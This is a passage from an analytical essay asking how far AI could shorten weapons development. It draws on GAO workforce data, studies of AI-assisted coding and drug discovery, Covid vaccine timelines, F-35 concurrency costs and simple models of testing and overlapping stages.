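Programme offices write requirements and help judge the technical side of bids, so a shortage of people there can delay a contract even when the contracting office has enough staff. For its July 2026 assessment, GAO asked 48 weapons programmes about their workforce:

- 40 reported problems such as staff cuts or difficulty hiring and keeping people.
- 37 had lost military, civilian or contractor staff.
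- 25 said that the Pentagon's freeze on civilian hiring made it harder to recruit.
- 12 reported higher workloads, and seven said they had lost valuable knowledge.

Most of the programmes that lost staff could not fully replace them. One lost 38% of its core staff in a year and replaced a third of them, which left it about a quarter smaller. AI would have to take over about a quarter of the programme's work just to restore the old workload per person.

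The queue formula shows why this might be the best time to introduce AI. Suppose an office has five reviewers like the overloaded lawyer, each with a separate list of cases, and one leaves. The other four now each receive a case every four days but still need 4.5 days to review it, so the backlog grows without limit. If AI cuts the work by 20%, to 3.6 days per case, they can just keep up, with an average wait of about 32 days.

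But checking AI's work takes experience, and some offices are losing it. One programme told GAO that it had lost both its most experienced people and the junior staff who would have become its next experts. Another said that a recruit from outside government takes eight months to a year to start contributing, including hiring and security clearance. A tool that explains the rules might train newcomers faster, as Haroun claims his does. It would help less if an AI system wrote a plausible requirement that no engineer could meet and nobody in the office knew enough to notice.

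### More bids, more errors and the official who signs

Companies can use AI too, and easier drafting may lead more of them to bid, or to submit longer bids. If that gave each reviewer a quarter more work, the effect would be much the same as losing one reviewer in five. The extra reviewing could cancel out the time the government saved by writing faster.

Officials can respond by asking for less writing. GAO describes 2022 guidance that encourages contracting staff to consider oral presentations, demonstrations of working products, and staged competitions that eliminate weaker bidders early. AI makes it easier to claim in writing that a seeker works, but a demonstration is much harder to fake. Demonstrations take time to arrange, so they suit a shortlist of three companies better than a field of 30.

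Errors are a more serious risk, because a small mistake can cause a long delay. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists inaccurate output among the risks of using AI in federal contracting for small businesses. Suppose AI saves 20 days on every award, but mistakes in its documents lead to protests that each add a 100-day delay. If an extra one in five awards draws a protest, the average saving falls to zero. Below that rate, AI still saves time on average, but each programme delayed by one of these protests finishes 80 days later than it would have without AI.

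The number of protests could also fall. People leave out clauses and contradict themselves in long documents, and the Army and Eudia tools are both meant to catch such mistakes. The result probably depends on how officials use AI. Haroun argues that AI should check what people write rather than write whole documents, because a contracting officer who didn't write a justification may be unable to defend it in a protest or an audit. Haroun sells a product that works this way, so he has an interest in the argument, but his concern is reasonable, especially for the choice of a winner.

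AI can't sign the contract, however good the documents are. A contracting officer has legal authority to commit public money, and approvals exist partly so that a particular person answers for the decision. An official could read an AI summary instead of the documents and sign in a minute, but the approval would then be little more than a formality.

This is a good objection to removing the official, but a weaker one to shortening the wait. An official who has the right information might need only an hour to decide, so an AI system that found the gaps in a file before it arrived could save several weeks of sending it back and forth. The government can also save time without AI by requiring fewer approvals. In 2018, GAO reported that purchases worth over $1 billion generally went through Pentagon peer reviews at three points before the contract was awarded. If each review took three weeks,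 dropping two would save six weeks.

Some of those checks prevent expensive mistakes. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise oversight while keeping the critical vetting steps. AI may help if it lowers the cost of each check enough for officials to keep the useful ones.

### What would settle the point

Without better records, nobody can reliably say how much of the time in a 300-day contract award is spent on work. To find out, the Pentagon would need to record when each file changes hands and how many hours people spend on it. It already has a system for tracking 12 steps in contracts worth over $250 million, from the approval of a purchasing plan to the award. But in fiscal year 2022 that system held only 110 awards, while the main federal database listed 845, according to GAO.

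The Army's trial could provide a fair comparison if similar purchases at other contracting centres continued without the new tools. *Augmenting Pre-Award Contracting Processes*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, recommends similar controlled pilots. The trial should measure time from a unit's initial request, because measuring from the tender would miss the drafting stage. If staff spent half as many hours on each contract and awards still took about 300 days, the sceptics would be right about this stage. A fall of 100 days or more, without more protests or rework, would be strong evidence that AI had reduced waiting time as well as staff hours.

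Even then, any measure of the time taken should run until units receive the weapon. GAO warns that the Pentagon has incentives to award huge development contracts and commit the money quickly. The Army's augmented-reality headset programme, for example, has gone through three acquisition efforts in eight years without producing a version that units can use.

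## What happened in software and drug development when AI sped up one stage

A major US weapons programme that starts this year will reach initial capability in about 2038 if it takes the average time, so nobody can yet observe how today's AI affects a programme from start to finish. Software and drug development provide earlier evidence because AI has already made an early stage much faster in both fields, and researchers have measured some of what happened afterwards.

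The sceptics and the two forms of the rejoinder would expect different results:

| Position | If AI writes code much faster | If AI finds new drugs much faster |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Little more finished software | Few extra drugs, and no sooner |
| Weak rejoinder | Queues for code review, then spending on review | Queues for trials, then spending on trials |
| Strong rejoinder | Review and release speed up as well | Trials become much shorter as well |

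### Twice as many code changes at one company

Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

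Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the old level. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools. They removed company-wide trends by using coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months as a comparison group. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The effect began with a jump of about 12% and grew as people used the tools more. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14% and 18%, and neither result is significant at the 5% level, although these methods probably understate an effect that grows over time.

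The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The value of the additional code is harder to judge.

Reviewers could not keep up. The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. Each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by using AI for review too:

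| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| AI review | 19% | 84% |

At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged changes took at least 66 hours from first commit to merging, and that cutoff fell in 2026. Among changes that a person reviewed with comments, the cutoff rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak of 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The company shortened the overall wait by sending fewer changes to careful human review, which remained slower than before.

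This fits the weak rejoinder well, since a queue formed at the next stage and the company then put resources there. Whether it also supports the strong rejoinder depends on how well AI reviews code. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with repairs than with new features. These rough measures miss many defects and outages. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, which linked AI use to more frequent delivery but less stable software, though it can't establish that AI caused the instability.

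The company was also an unusually good place to use AI. It set no spending limit on the tools, and the average cost of one of them rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Output rose by 44% in code collections created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. Weapons stay in service for decades and run a lot of old software, so the figure for older code may be a better guide to how AI would affect weapons software.

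### From code to released software

A merged change must still go through more stages before it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several of these stages using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

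With all the tools together, commits (saved bundles of related changes) rose by 180%, projects by about 50%, and releases (the numbered versions that developers publish) by only 30%. The table gives the effects of autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, and of interactive agents, which write and edit code while the developer supervises.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
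|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of the weak-link model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with new human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. If one stage's output grows by a factor A and people put no more effort into the next stage, the next stage's output grows by

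(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied the lines of code by about 3.3. Applying the formula five times, from lines of code up to releases, gives 9% more releases, close to the 10% in the data. If autocomplete had produced unlimited code, A⁻³ would be zero and releases would still have risen by only a little over 9%. Tripling the code therefore gave almost all the increase in releases that faster code writing could produce by itself.

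Interactive agents raised releases by about 20%, twice that ceiling. In the model, a gain this large is possible only if AI also helps with later stages, and these agents can summarise changes for a reviewer, for example, as well as write code. The sceptics' arithmetic therefore works for a tool confined to one stage, but tools that also help with later stages lend support to the rejoinder.

The 20% figure calls for some caution. Users of one agent, Claude Code, published 29% more releases, but the estimates for GitHub's and OpenAI's interactive agents are close to zero. The measure also covers only developers who had published something shortly before adopting the tool. Some developers may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. Those who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run. That is far below the 109% for interactive agents, but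 it suggests that AI may not account for the whole increase.

The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. The share of new Apple apps that received fewer than ten ratings in those three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The number that received ten or more may still have grown, since 14% of 100,000 is more than 21% of 50,000. Demirer and his co-authors can't tell whether the new apps were worse or whether users didn't find them.

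Their estimates mostly cover the period between five and seven months after a developer adopted a tool, which gives companies little time to reorganise. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to make coding teams smaller and move resources to merging, releasing and maintaining software. If companies do that, releases could rise further even without better AI. The results are therefore better evidence of the short-term effects of speeding up one stage than of the long-term effects.

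### Faster discovery and longer trials

Drug discovery means finding a target in the body that a drug could act on, then designing a molecule that acts on it. The best-known example of AI shortening this stage is rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, this took about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years.

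The drug then had to go through trials. Phase I usually tests safety in a few people, Phase II tests whether the drug helps patients, and Phase III tries to confirm the benefit in many more. Rentosertib entered Phase I in 2021. In a later trial of 71 patients at 21 sites in China, those who took the drug tolerated it well, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. According to *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), by the technology vendor IntuitionLabs, US regulators had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed as of October 2026, and rentosertib had come closest. Discovery took a year and a half, but five years after the first trial began, the drug still wasn't on the US market.

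The drug industry's median clinical development time was 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which runs trials and analyses data for drug companies. If AI cuts discovery from 4.5 years to 1.5 and clinical development still takes 10, the total falls from 14.5 years to 11.5. That makes the whole process 1.26 times as fast, almost the same as the 1.29-fold speedup from tenfold faster design in the invented 144-month weapons programme. Both totals leave out the laboratory and animal safety studies between discovery and the first human trial.

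Trials have not become shorter so far. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive, gives median development times of 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. The time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months between 2024 and 2025. Gaps between one trial and the next also grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

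The median of 10 years is a poor test of today's AI, because a drug that finished a decade of trials in 2025 started them in about 2015. GAO's average for weapons has the same problem. Enrolment times are more recent, and their increase is evidence against the strong rejoinder, though they rose partly because companies changed which diseases they study. The gaps between trials may be the most relevant to weapons, because they come partly from late decisions and poor preparation, which AI could help with.

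AI can also speed up the paperwork in drug development. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) found that a system called AutoIND cut the time to draft applications for permission to start human trials by about 97%, though people still had to correct and complete the drafts. As with the Army's contracting tools, the figure doesn't show whether any trials started sooner.

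### More successes from the same number of trials

AI could also increase the number of new drugs by making fewer candidates fail. The evidence so far is encouraging for Phase I but not for Phase II. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts from an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, who followed drugs from companies built around AI. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives a newer comparison of programmes at small drug companies over the latest three-year period.

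| Phase | Usual success rate | Jayatunga's AI drugs | Roland's AI programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 40–65% | 21 of 24 (88%) | 75% |
| II | About 40% | 4 of 10 (40%) | Similar to programmes without AI |
| III | – | Too few results | Too few results |

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* plausibly attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Success in Phase I depends mostly on the molecule's properties, such as its safety and how long it stays in the body, and AI seems good at designing molecules with those properties. Success in Phase II depends on whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which remains a question about the disease. DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug, had a good safety record in Phase I, but its developers dropped it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*.

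Even the Phase I advantage is uncertain. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection that most AI programmes work on well-understood diseases and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supplied much of the data themselves. The Phase II sample is also very small, with 4 successes out of 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%, so AI could have made Phase II success much more or much less likely without the data showing it.

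A higher success rate raises output even when every trial takes as long as before. Suppose 50% of drugs pass Phase I, 40% of those pass Phase II, and 54% of those get through Phase III and approval. Then 100 drugs entering trials produce

100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.54 = 10.8 approved drugs

The invented rates multiply to 10.8%, the industry's overall success rate in 2023 according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023*. If AI raises the Phase I rate to 75%, the same 100 drugs produce 16.2 approvals, 50% more.

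But this assumes that Phase II can take 75 drugs instead of 50. If companies can run only 50 Phase II trials, the number of approvals stays at 10.8, and the better Phase I rate only lets them start with 67 drugs instead of 100. Raising the Phase II rate from 40% to 60% would produce 16.2 approvals from the same 50 trials, provided Phase III could take the extra drugs. A higher success rate increases output if it applies at or after the bottleneck, but only saves effort if it applies earlier. AI's apparent advantage in Phase I may therefore be worth less than it looks.

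In 2024, drug companies' higher success rate in Phase III outweighed their longer trials. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) measures this with an index that combines success rates with the length and complexity of trials. The index rose from 10.9 in 2023 to 11.7 in 2024, but it had been above 15 until 2019, so the recovery was partial. IQVIA does not attribute the rise to AI.

Better designs can increase the number of weapons that pass testing in the same way. Suppose a test range can host four campaigns a year, half of all campaigns end in failure, and engineers repair each failed weapon and test it again. On average, two weapons pass each year. If better designs raise the pass rate to 80%, 3.2 weapons pass each year, or 60% more, even though each test takes as long as before.

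A higher pass rate would also make weapons arrive sooner. At a pass rate of 50%, a weapon needs one repeat campaign on average, compared with a quarter of one at 80%. If each repeat takes 12 months of rebuilding and retesting, as in the earlier example, the higher rate saves an average of nine months per weapon. A drug company usually can't repair a molecule in the middle of a trial, so a failure often ends the project. Higher success rates therefore do less to shorten the path of a drug that would have passed anyway.

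### How far the comparison holds for weapons

The later stages are probably harder to speed up for weapons than for software. A company can copy a finished program for a million users at almost no cost, while a missile maker has to build every missile. Programmers can often reverse a faulty change within minutes, so the company in the pull-request study took a limited risk when it reduced human review. A fault in delivered missiles could mean recalling all of them. The software company could also decide on its own to reduce review, whereas a missile contractor can't decide to skip operational tests.

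The surplus of unused apps is a weaker warning for weapons, because a missile maker usually has a government contract before it starts production. But the government is a single buyer with a fixed budget. If AI produced 100 good designs, most would compete for the same money, and the number contractors could finish would matter little.

Drug development resembles weapons development more closely than software development does. Both need long physical tests, and an official has to judge the results. But drug trials may be harder to shorten than weapons tests. Patients have to volunteer, and doctors have to wait to see whether they get better. A test flight lasts minutes, and engineers understand airflow and metal much better than anyone understands most diseases. So simulation should be able to replace more missile firings than trial patients, at least for designs close to ones that have already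 flown.

Drug companies also have strong reasons to hurry, because delays use up months of patent-protected sales. They still take about 10 years to develop a drug, which is some evidence for the sceptics, since weapons contractors with one government customer may have less to gain from finishing early. Pandemic vaccines reached people much faster, but mainly because companies and governments rearranged the stages.

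The difference between Phase I and Phase II suggests that AI-designed weapons might still fail in operational tests. AI may help a missile pass bench tests of properties that engineers specified in advance, such as the strength of a fin. It might help less to prevent the most expensive failures, which occur when an operational test reveals that the enemy has an easy countermeasure or that tired soldiers press the wrong switch.

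Counting finished weapons could be a very slow way to find out whether AI raises the pass rate. To detect a rise from 40% to 60% with reasonable confidence, analysts would need results from roughly 100 programmes that used AI and 100 that did not. GAO's assessment covers only 104 programmes, and the results of others are secret. Analysts could get an answer much sooner from component tests, because one programme may run hundreds of them.

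## Whether stages can be overlapped, skipped or avoided

Amdahl's law assumes that a programme's stages and their order are fixed, but the people who run the programme can change both. They can start one stage before the previous one ends, leave out part of a stage, or choose a weapon that needs less work. Choosing another weapon resembles Gustafson's reply to Amdahl, because it changes the job instead of speeding it up. States could do all of this before AI existed, so the relevant question is how much AI adds to their ability to do it.

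### Starting production before testing ends

Concurrency means starting production of a weapon before engineers finish developing and testing it. In the hypothetical 144-month programme, testing takes 36 months and first production takes 24. If production starts 12 months before testing ends, troops get the weapon after 132 months, although no stage has become faster. If production and testing start on the same day, the two stages together take 36 months instead of 60, and the programme takes 120.

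Overlapping stages saves some of the same months that AI could save. When production runs entirely alongside testing, robots that halve production time don't get weapons fielded sooner, because the finished weapons still have to wait for the test results. AI that shortens testing saves at most 12 months, because beyond that point production takes longer than testing.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

Vaccines have traditionally taken more than ten years to develop, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*. The table shows how quickly Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) developed one against Covid-19. The dates come from the scientific review *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* and from Moderna (2020).

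| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese authorities share the virus's genome |
| 13 January | Moderna and NIH scientists settle the vaccine's design |
| 16 March | NIH announces that the first volunteer has received a dose |
| 18 December | US regulators authorise emergency use |
| End of December | Moderna expects to have delivered about 20 million doses |

Design took two of the 342 days between the genome and the authorisation. If an AI system had done it in an hour, the vaccine would have arrived at most two days sooner, so design was not the bottleneck. But the later stages, which normally take years, took about 11 months. The vaccine's development therefore supports the sceptics on design, but it also shows that the other stages can get much shorter.

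GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review of the US government's vaccine programme, describes how companies saved time by starting large-scale manufacturing during the trials, running some animal studies alongside human trials, and beginning the largest human trials before the first ones had finished. One company took three weeks to review its Phase II data and start moving to Phase III, when the review might normally have taken six months. People worked faster because the review was urgent, and they did it without AI. In a weapons programme, AI might save similar time without an emergency.

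The main risk of early production was that the government would pay for doses nobody could use, since the public received none until regulators had seen the trial results. GAO reports that US departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. The total for development and advance purchases before the trials finished was over $18 billion, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*.

The gamble was easy to justify. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing and delivering the vaccines cost $79.4 billion worldwide. Its lowest estimate of the return is about $60 for every dollar spent, so governments could have paid for several failed vaccines and the benefits would still have far exceeded the cost. Few weapons programmes could expect such a return, at least in peacetime.

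Production then became a bottleneck. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million of the 200 million doses due by the end of March, and one factory was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within a week. Poor quality control at another plant, in Baltimore, eventually wasted 525 million doses (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022), a loss that an AI system would not have prevented even if it had predicted the trial results perfectly.

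The two-day design also depended on years of earlier work. *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens* traces a key part of the design, a stabilised form of the virus's spike protein, to research on MERS, a related disease. Moderna had already tested vaccines of the same general type on more than 2,000 volunteers in nine trials. The closest military equivalent would be a new seeker for a missile that has already flown many times. Starting production early would be riskier for an entirely new missile.

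### The F-35's refits

Overlap gets expensive when tests find faults in weapons that have already been built. In 2006 the F-35 programme planned to start production with less than 1% of its testing complete. GAO recommended waiting until flight tests showed that the aircraft performed as expected, but the Pentagon considered the risk acceptable and went ahead. In 2013 GAO compared purchases with flight-test progress, which it measured in test points, the specific conditions that test flights have to check.

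| Fiscal year | Aircraft bought so far | Cost so far | Test points complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 58 | $14.3 billion | 2% |
| 2012 | 121 | $27.6 billion | 22% |
| 2016 (planned) | 289 | $57.8 billion | 91% |

Tests found cracks in the F-35's structure, among other faults. The programme office expected to spend about $900 million refitting aircraft from the first four annual contracts and $827 million on those from the next six. A year earlier, the forecast for the first four had been $373 million, according to Fox Business' *Retrofits to add $1.7 billion to cost of F-35*.

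Refits would cost about $15.5 million each for the 58 aircraft in the first four contracts, and about $3.6 million each for the next 231. Later aircraft need fewer changes because testers have had more time to find the faults. This is a reason to build slowly at first, even if production starts early.

The US services declared initial capability long before the F-35's simulator was ready for the last operational tests. The $1.7 billion, about 3% of the $57.8 billion purchase, might be a reasonable price for getting the aircraft years earlier, but it is a projection from 2013 and leaves out other costs of overlap. GAO traced much of the programme's cost and schedule problems to overlap and to decisions that officials made with too little knowledge. POGO warned that some early aircraft might never reach the full combat standard.

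The F-35 programme continued to overlap production and testing. In 2022 it was buying up to 152 aircraft a year before operational testing ended, according to a GAO warning quoted in Defense One (2022). During a later upgrade, new F-35s went from the factory into storage because the new hardware and software weren't ready, a delay that Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes to concurrency. In that case, overlap produced more aircraft but didn't get them to squadrons sooner.

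Faster design might have prevented a more recent loss. The US Navy ordered six frigates, for over $3.4 billion, before completing their basic and functional design. GAO reports that the Navy cancelled work on four in November 2025 and is reviewing the other two. If AI had helped engineers finish the design a year or two sooner, the Navy would have had less reason to order the ships before the design was complete. Officials might still have done so, because they have an incentive to commit money quickly.

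### What overlap costs on average

Suppose a factory builds 100 missiles in the last 12 months of testing. With probability q, the tests reveal a fault that requires a refit of all 100, at $0.5 million each. The refit takes eight months, while building a new batch would take 12, and engineers need the same time to redesign the faulty part either way. Overlap then saves 12 months if the missiles are sound and four if they aren't:

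expected refit cost = q × $50 million

expected time saved = 12 − 8q months

| Chance of a refit (q) | Expected cost | Expected months saved | Cost per month saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $40 million | 5.6 | $7.1 million |
| 0.4 | $20 million | 8.8 | $2.3 million |
| 0.1 | $5 million | 11.2 | $0.4 million |

If AI predicted enough faults to lower q from 0.4 to 0.1, it would save 2.4 months and $15 million on average. Overlap would save 8.8 months even without AI, so in this example AI mainly lowers the expected cost of overlapping. A state that expected war within a year would probably overlap the stages at any of these costs, but a finance ministry in peacetime might agree to it only at the lowest.

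AI matters more when engineers can't repair the fault. If the state had to scrap all 100 missiles, at $2 million each, the expected loss would be $80 million with a 40% chance of a fault and $20 million with a 10% chance.

Whether AI lowers q in practice is an open question. Simulation before production starts should expose some faults, but not bad workmanship of the kind that spoiled the vaccines in Baltimore. The F-35's refit forecast more than doubled in a year, so officials may also be poor judges of q. Analysts could gather evidence of AI's effect on q by comparing the faults an AI system predicted before production with the faults testers later found.

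Officials might also respond to a lower q by building more missiles before the tests end. If AI halved q from 0.4 to 0.2 and the state then built 300 missiles early instead of 100, the expected refit bill would rise from $20 million to $30 million. This could still make sense because more units would get missiles early, but AI would not have made the programme cheaper.

AI could help with refits by keeping track of the different repairs and manuals each batch needs when a factory changes the design several times during production. If the fault is in the software, the repair may need no new parts. But software can also hold up finished aircraft, as it did with the F-35s in storage.

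### Accepting less testing

A state that is at war or fears a rival may give troops a weapon after fewer tests. This saves time whether or not the state uses AI, so a report that a ministry adopted AI and halved its testing time would not show how much of the saving came from AI.

Suppose a missile needs 22 test firings, one every four weeks, for a total of 88 weeks. The ministry decides that 11 are enough, and AI speeds up the analysis so that the range can fire every three weeks. The campaign now takes 33 weeks, which saves 55. AI accounts for between 11 and 22 of those weeks, depending on which change people count first, so a press release that credited it with all 55 would overstate its effect. Halving the number of firings would have saved 44 weeks without any AI, and faster analysis then saves another 11. If the ministry had kept all 22 firings, faster analysis would have saved 22 weeks.

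The shorter campaign also provides weaker evidence, since 11 successes in a row support a reliability of only about 81% instead of 90%. If simulation made up for the missing firings, the ministry would be as sure of the missile as before, and the time saved would be due to AI. Otherwise the ministry has accepted more risk. One test is whether officials would have approved the missile after 11 firings without the simulation.

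COVID-19 vaccine developers replaced some testing with existing data and skipped other testing. Several relied on data from earlier vaccines of the same type, and one company had more than ten previous animal toxicology studies to draw on. Those studies provided some of the information that new tests would have, much as a validated simulation would. But another company told GAO that it had no time to find the minimum effective dose, so it might be giving people more vaccine than they needed. Regulators also authorised the first two vaccines after a median follow-up of two months, whereas a full licence typically requires at least six. More people got vaccinated during the pandemic as a result, but regulators knew less about the vaccines when they authorised them.

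AI could lead states to take more risks even if it doesn't speed up testing. A government that believes a rival is using AI to field weapons quickly may cut its own tests, even if it is wrong about the rival. Some of the weapons would then reach units sooner, and others would fail in combat or come back for repair. AI-written test reports could make this worse if officials mistook persuasive writing for evidence.

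#### A shorter procedure

The Pentagon's five-year route, the middle tier of acquisition, shortens the procedure but does not make the engineering easier. Of the 40 programmes that entered it, 18 began with immature technologies. GAO found that nine programmes that began with several immature technologies had made limited progress maturing them. In seven of eight current programmes, the technologies were still immature.

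The vaccine developers, by contrast, had the advantage of using a technology that companies had already tried in people. GAO recommended that programmes on the rapid route either start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed. AI might help technologies mature faster by improving the design of experiments and the analysis of failures, which would make more weapons ready for the rapid route. But if AI only helped officials complete the entry paperwork, more programmes might start before their technology was ready.

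### Choosing weapons that are quick to field

A state can also avoid slow stages by choosing a weapon that doesn't need them. The online essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that AI will make some very dangerous weapons much cheaper, mainly by replacing scarce expertise. As AI gets cheaper, weapons that need a lot of specialist knowledge but no expensive materials or factories should become available to many more states and groups. The essay puts biological, chemical and cyber weapons in this category, but says nuclear weapons would still require enrichment and large-scale industry.

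The essay's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. The essay attributes the failures to poor understanding. If so, AI advice could have removed that obstacle. But one cult is weak evidence that lack of knowledge usually stops such groups, because practical skill and secrecy matter too. The essay is mostly about the spread of weapons to terrorists and small states, and it doesn't estimate how long any weapon takes to test or field.

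For military fielding, the argument is strongest for weapons that depend mostly on software. A cyberweapon needs no missile factory, and its makers can test it on copies of the target's software. Drones need factories, but better software can make each drone more useful. According to the essay, a drone survival rate of just 20% knocked out a third of Ukraine's electrical grid in a week. If AI navigation raised that rate to 40%, twice as many drones would arrive, the same gain as doubling the factory's output.

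Cheap weapons can also need fewer tests, because a buyer can accept more failures. By the formula used for the missile, showing with 90% confidence that a weapon works at least half the time takes four firings without a failure, compared with 22 for 90% reliability. An army that can send ten cheap drones at a target may accept the lower reliability. But sending more drones helps only if they fail for different reasons, and an enemy that can jam one may be able to jam all ten. The army would also have to test that the drones are safe for its own soldiers to handle.

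The argument is much weaker for weapons that nobody has built. The essay suggests that drones the size of a bumblebee should be possible because bees can fly and navigate. This suggests that physics allows such drones, but engineers would still have to find a small enough power source, build prototypes and set up factories. A new weapon like this would have to start at the beginning of the usual path even if AI helped design it, while an improved version of an existing drone could skip much of that path.

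### The fastest weapon and the average one

GAO's 12-year average covers the Pentagon's costliest programmes, which are the least likely to be quick. It is a good measure of how long a new submarine or fighter takes, but a poor guide to how soon a state could become more dangerous to its neighbours, because that depends on the fastest weapon that would make a real difference.

Suppose a state is developing ten weapons. Nine will take 12 years each and one, a cheap drone, will take one year. The average is 10.9 years, but a neighbour has only a year to prepare before the first weapon arrives. If AI halves the drone's time to six months, the average falls only to 10.85 years. An analyst who looked only at the average would conclude that AI had changed almost nothing, although the neighbour would have lost half its warning time.

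More designs can also lead to a first success sooner, even if AI doesn't speed up any single programme. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of producing a useful weapon within two years, independently of the others. With ten projects, the chance that at least one succeeds in that time is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 projects, it is about 92%. Running 50 projects requires enough money, test ranges and workshops, which a state might have for small drones but not for hypersonic missiles.

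The sceptics' best reply is that some important capabilities have no quick substitute. Drones, for example, can't replace submarines that carry nuclear missiles under the ocean for months. Large warships are also among the slowest weapons to build. GAO found that five of the US Navy's major shipbuilding programmes each have at least one ship that is at least 42 months late. For a state that needs such ships, the long average and its causes are still the right things to study.

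A rival could make a navy's submarines less useful without building its own, though. It might use cheap drones to attack them in port, or build many small sensors to look for them at sea. Finding a submarine in deep water is far harder than attacking one at a pier, and the sensors would also need testing. But if just the attacks in port became practical within two years, the navy would have to protect its submarines long before it could replace them.
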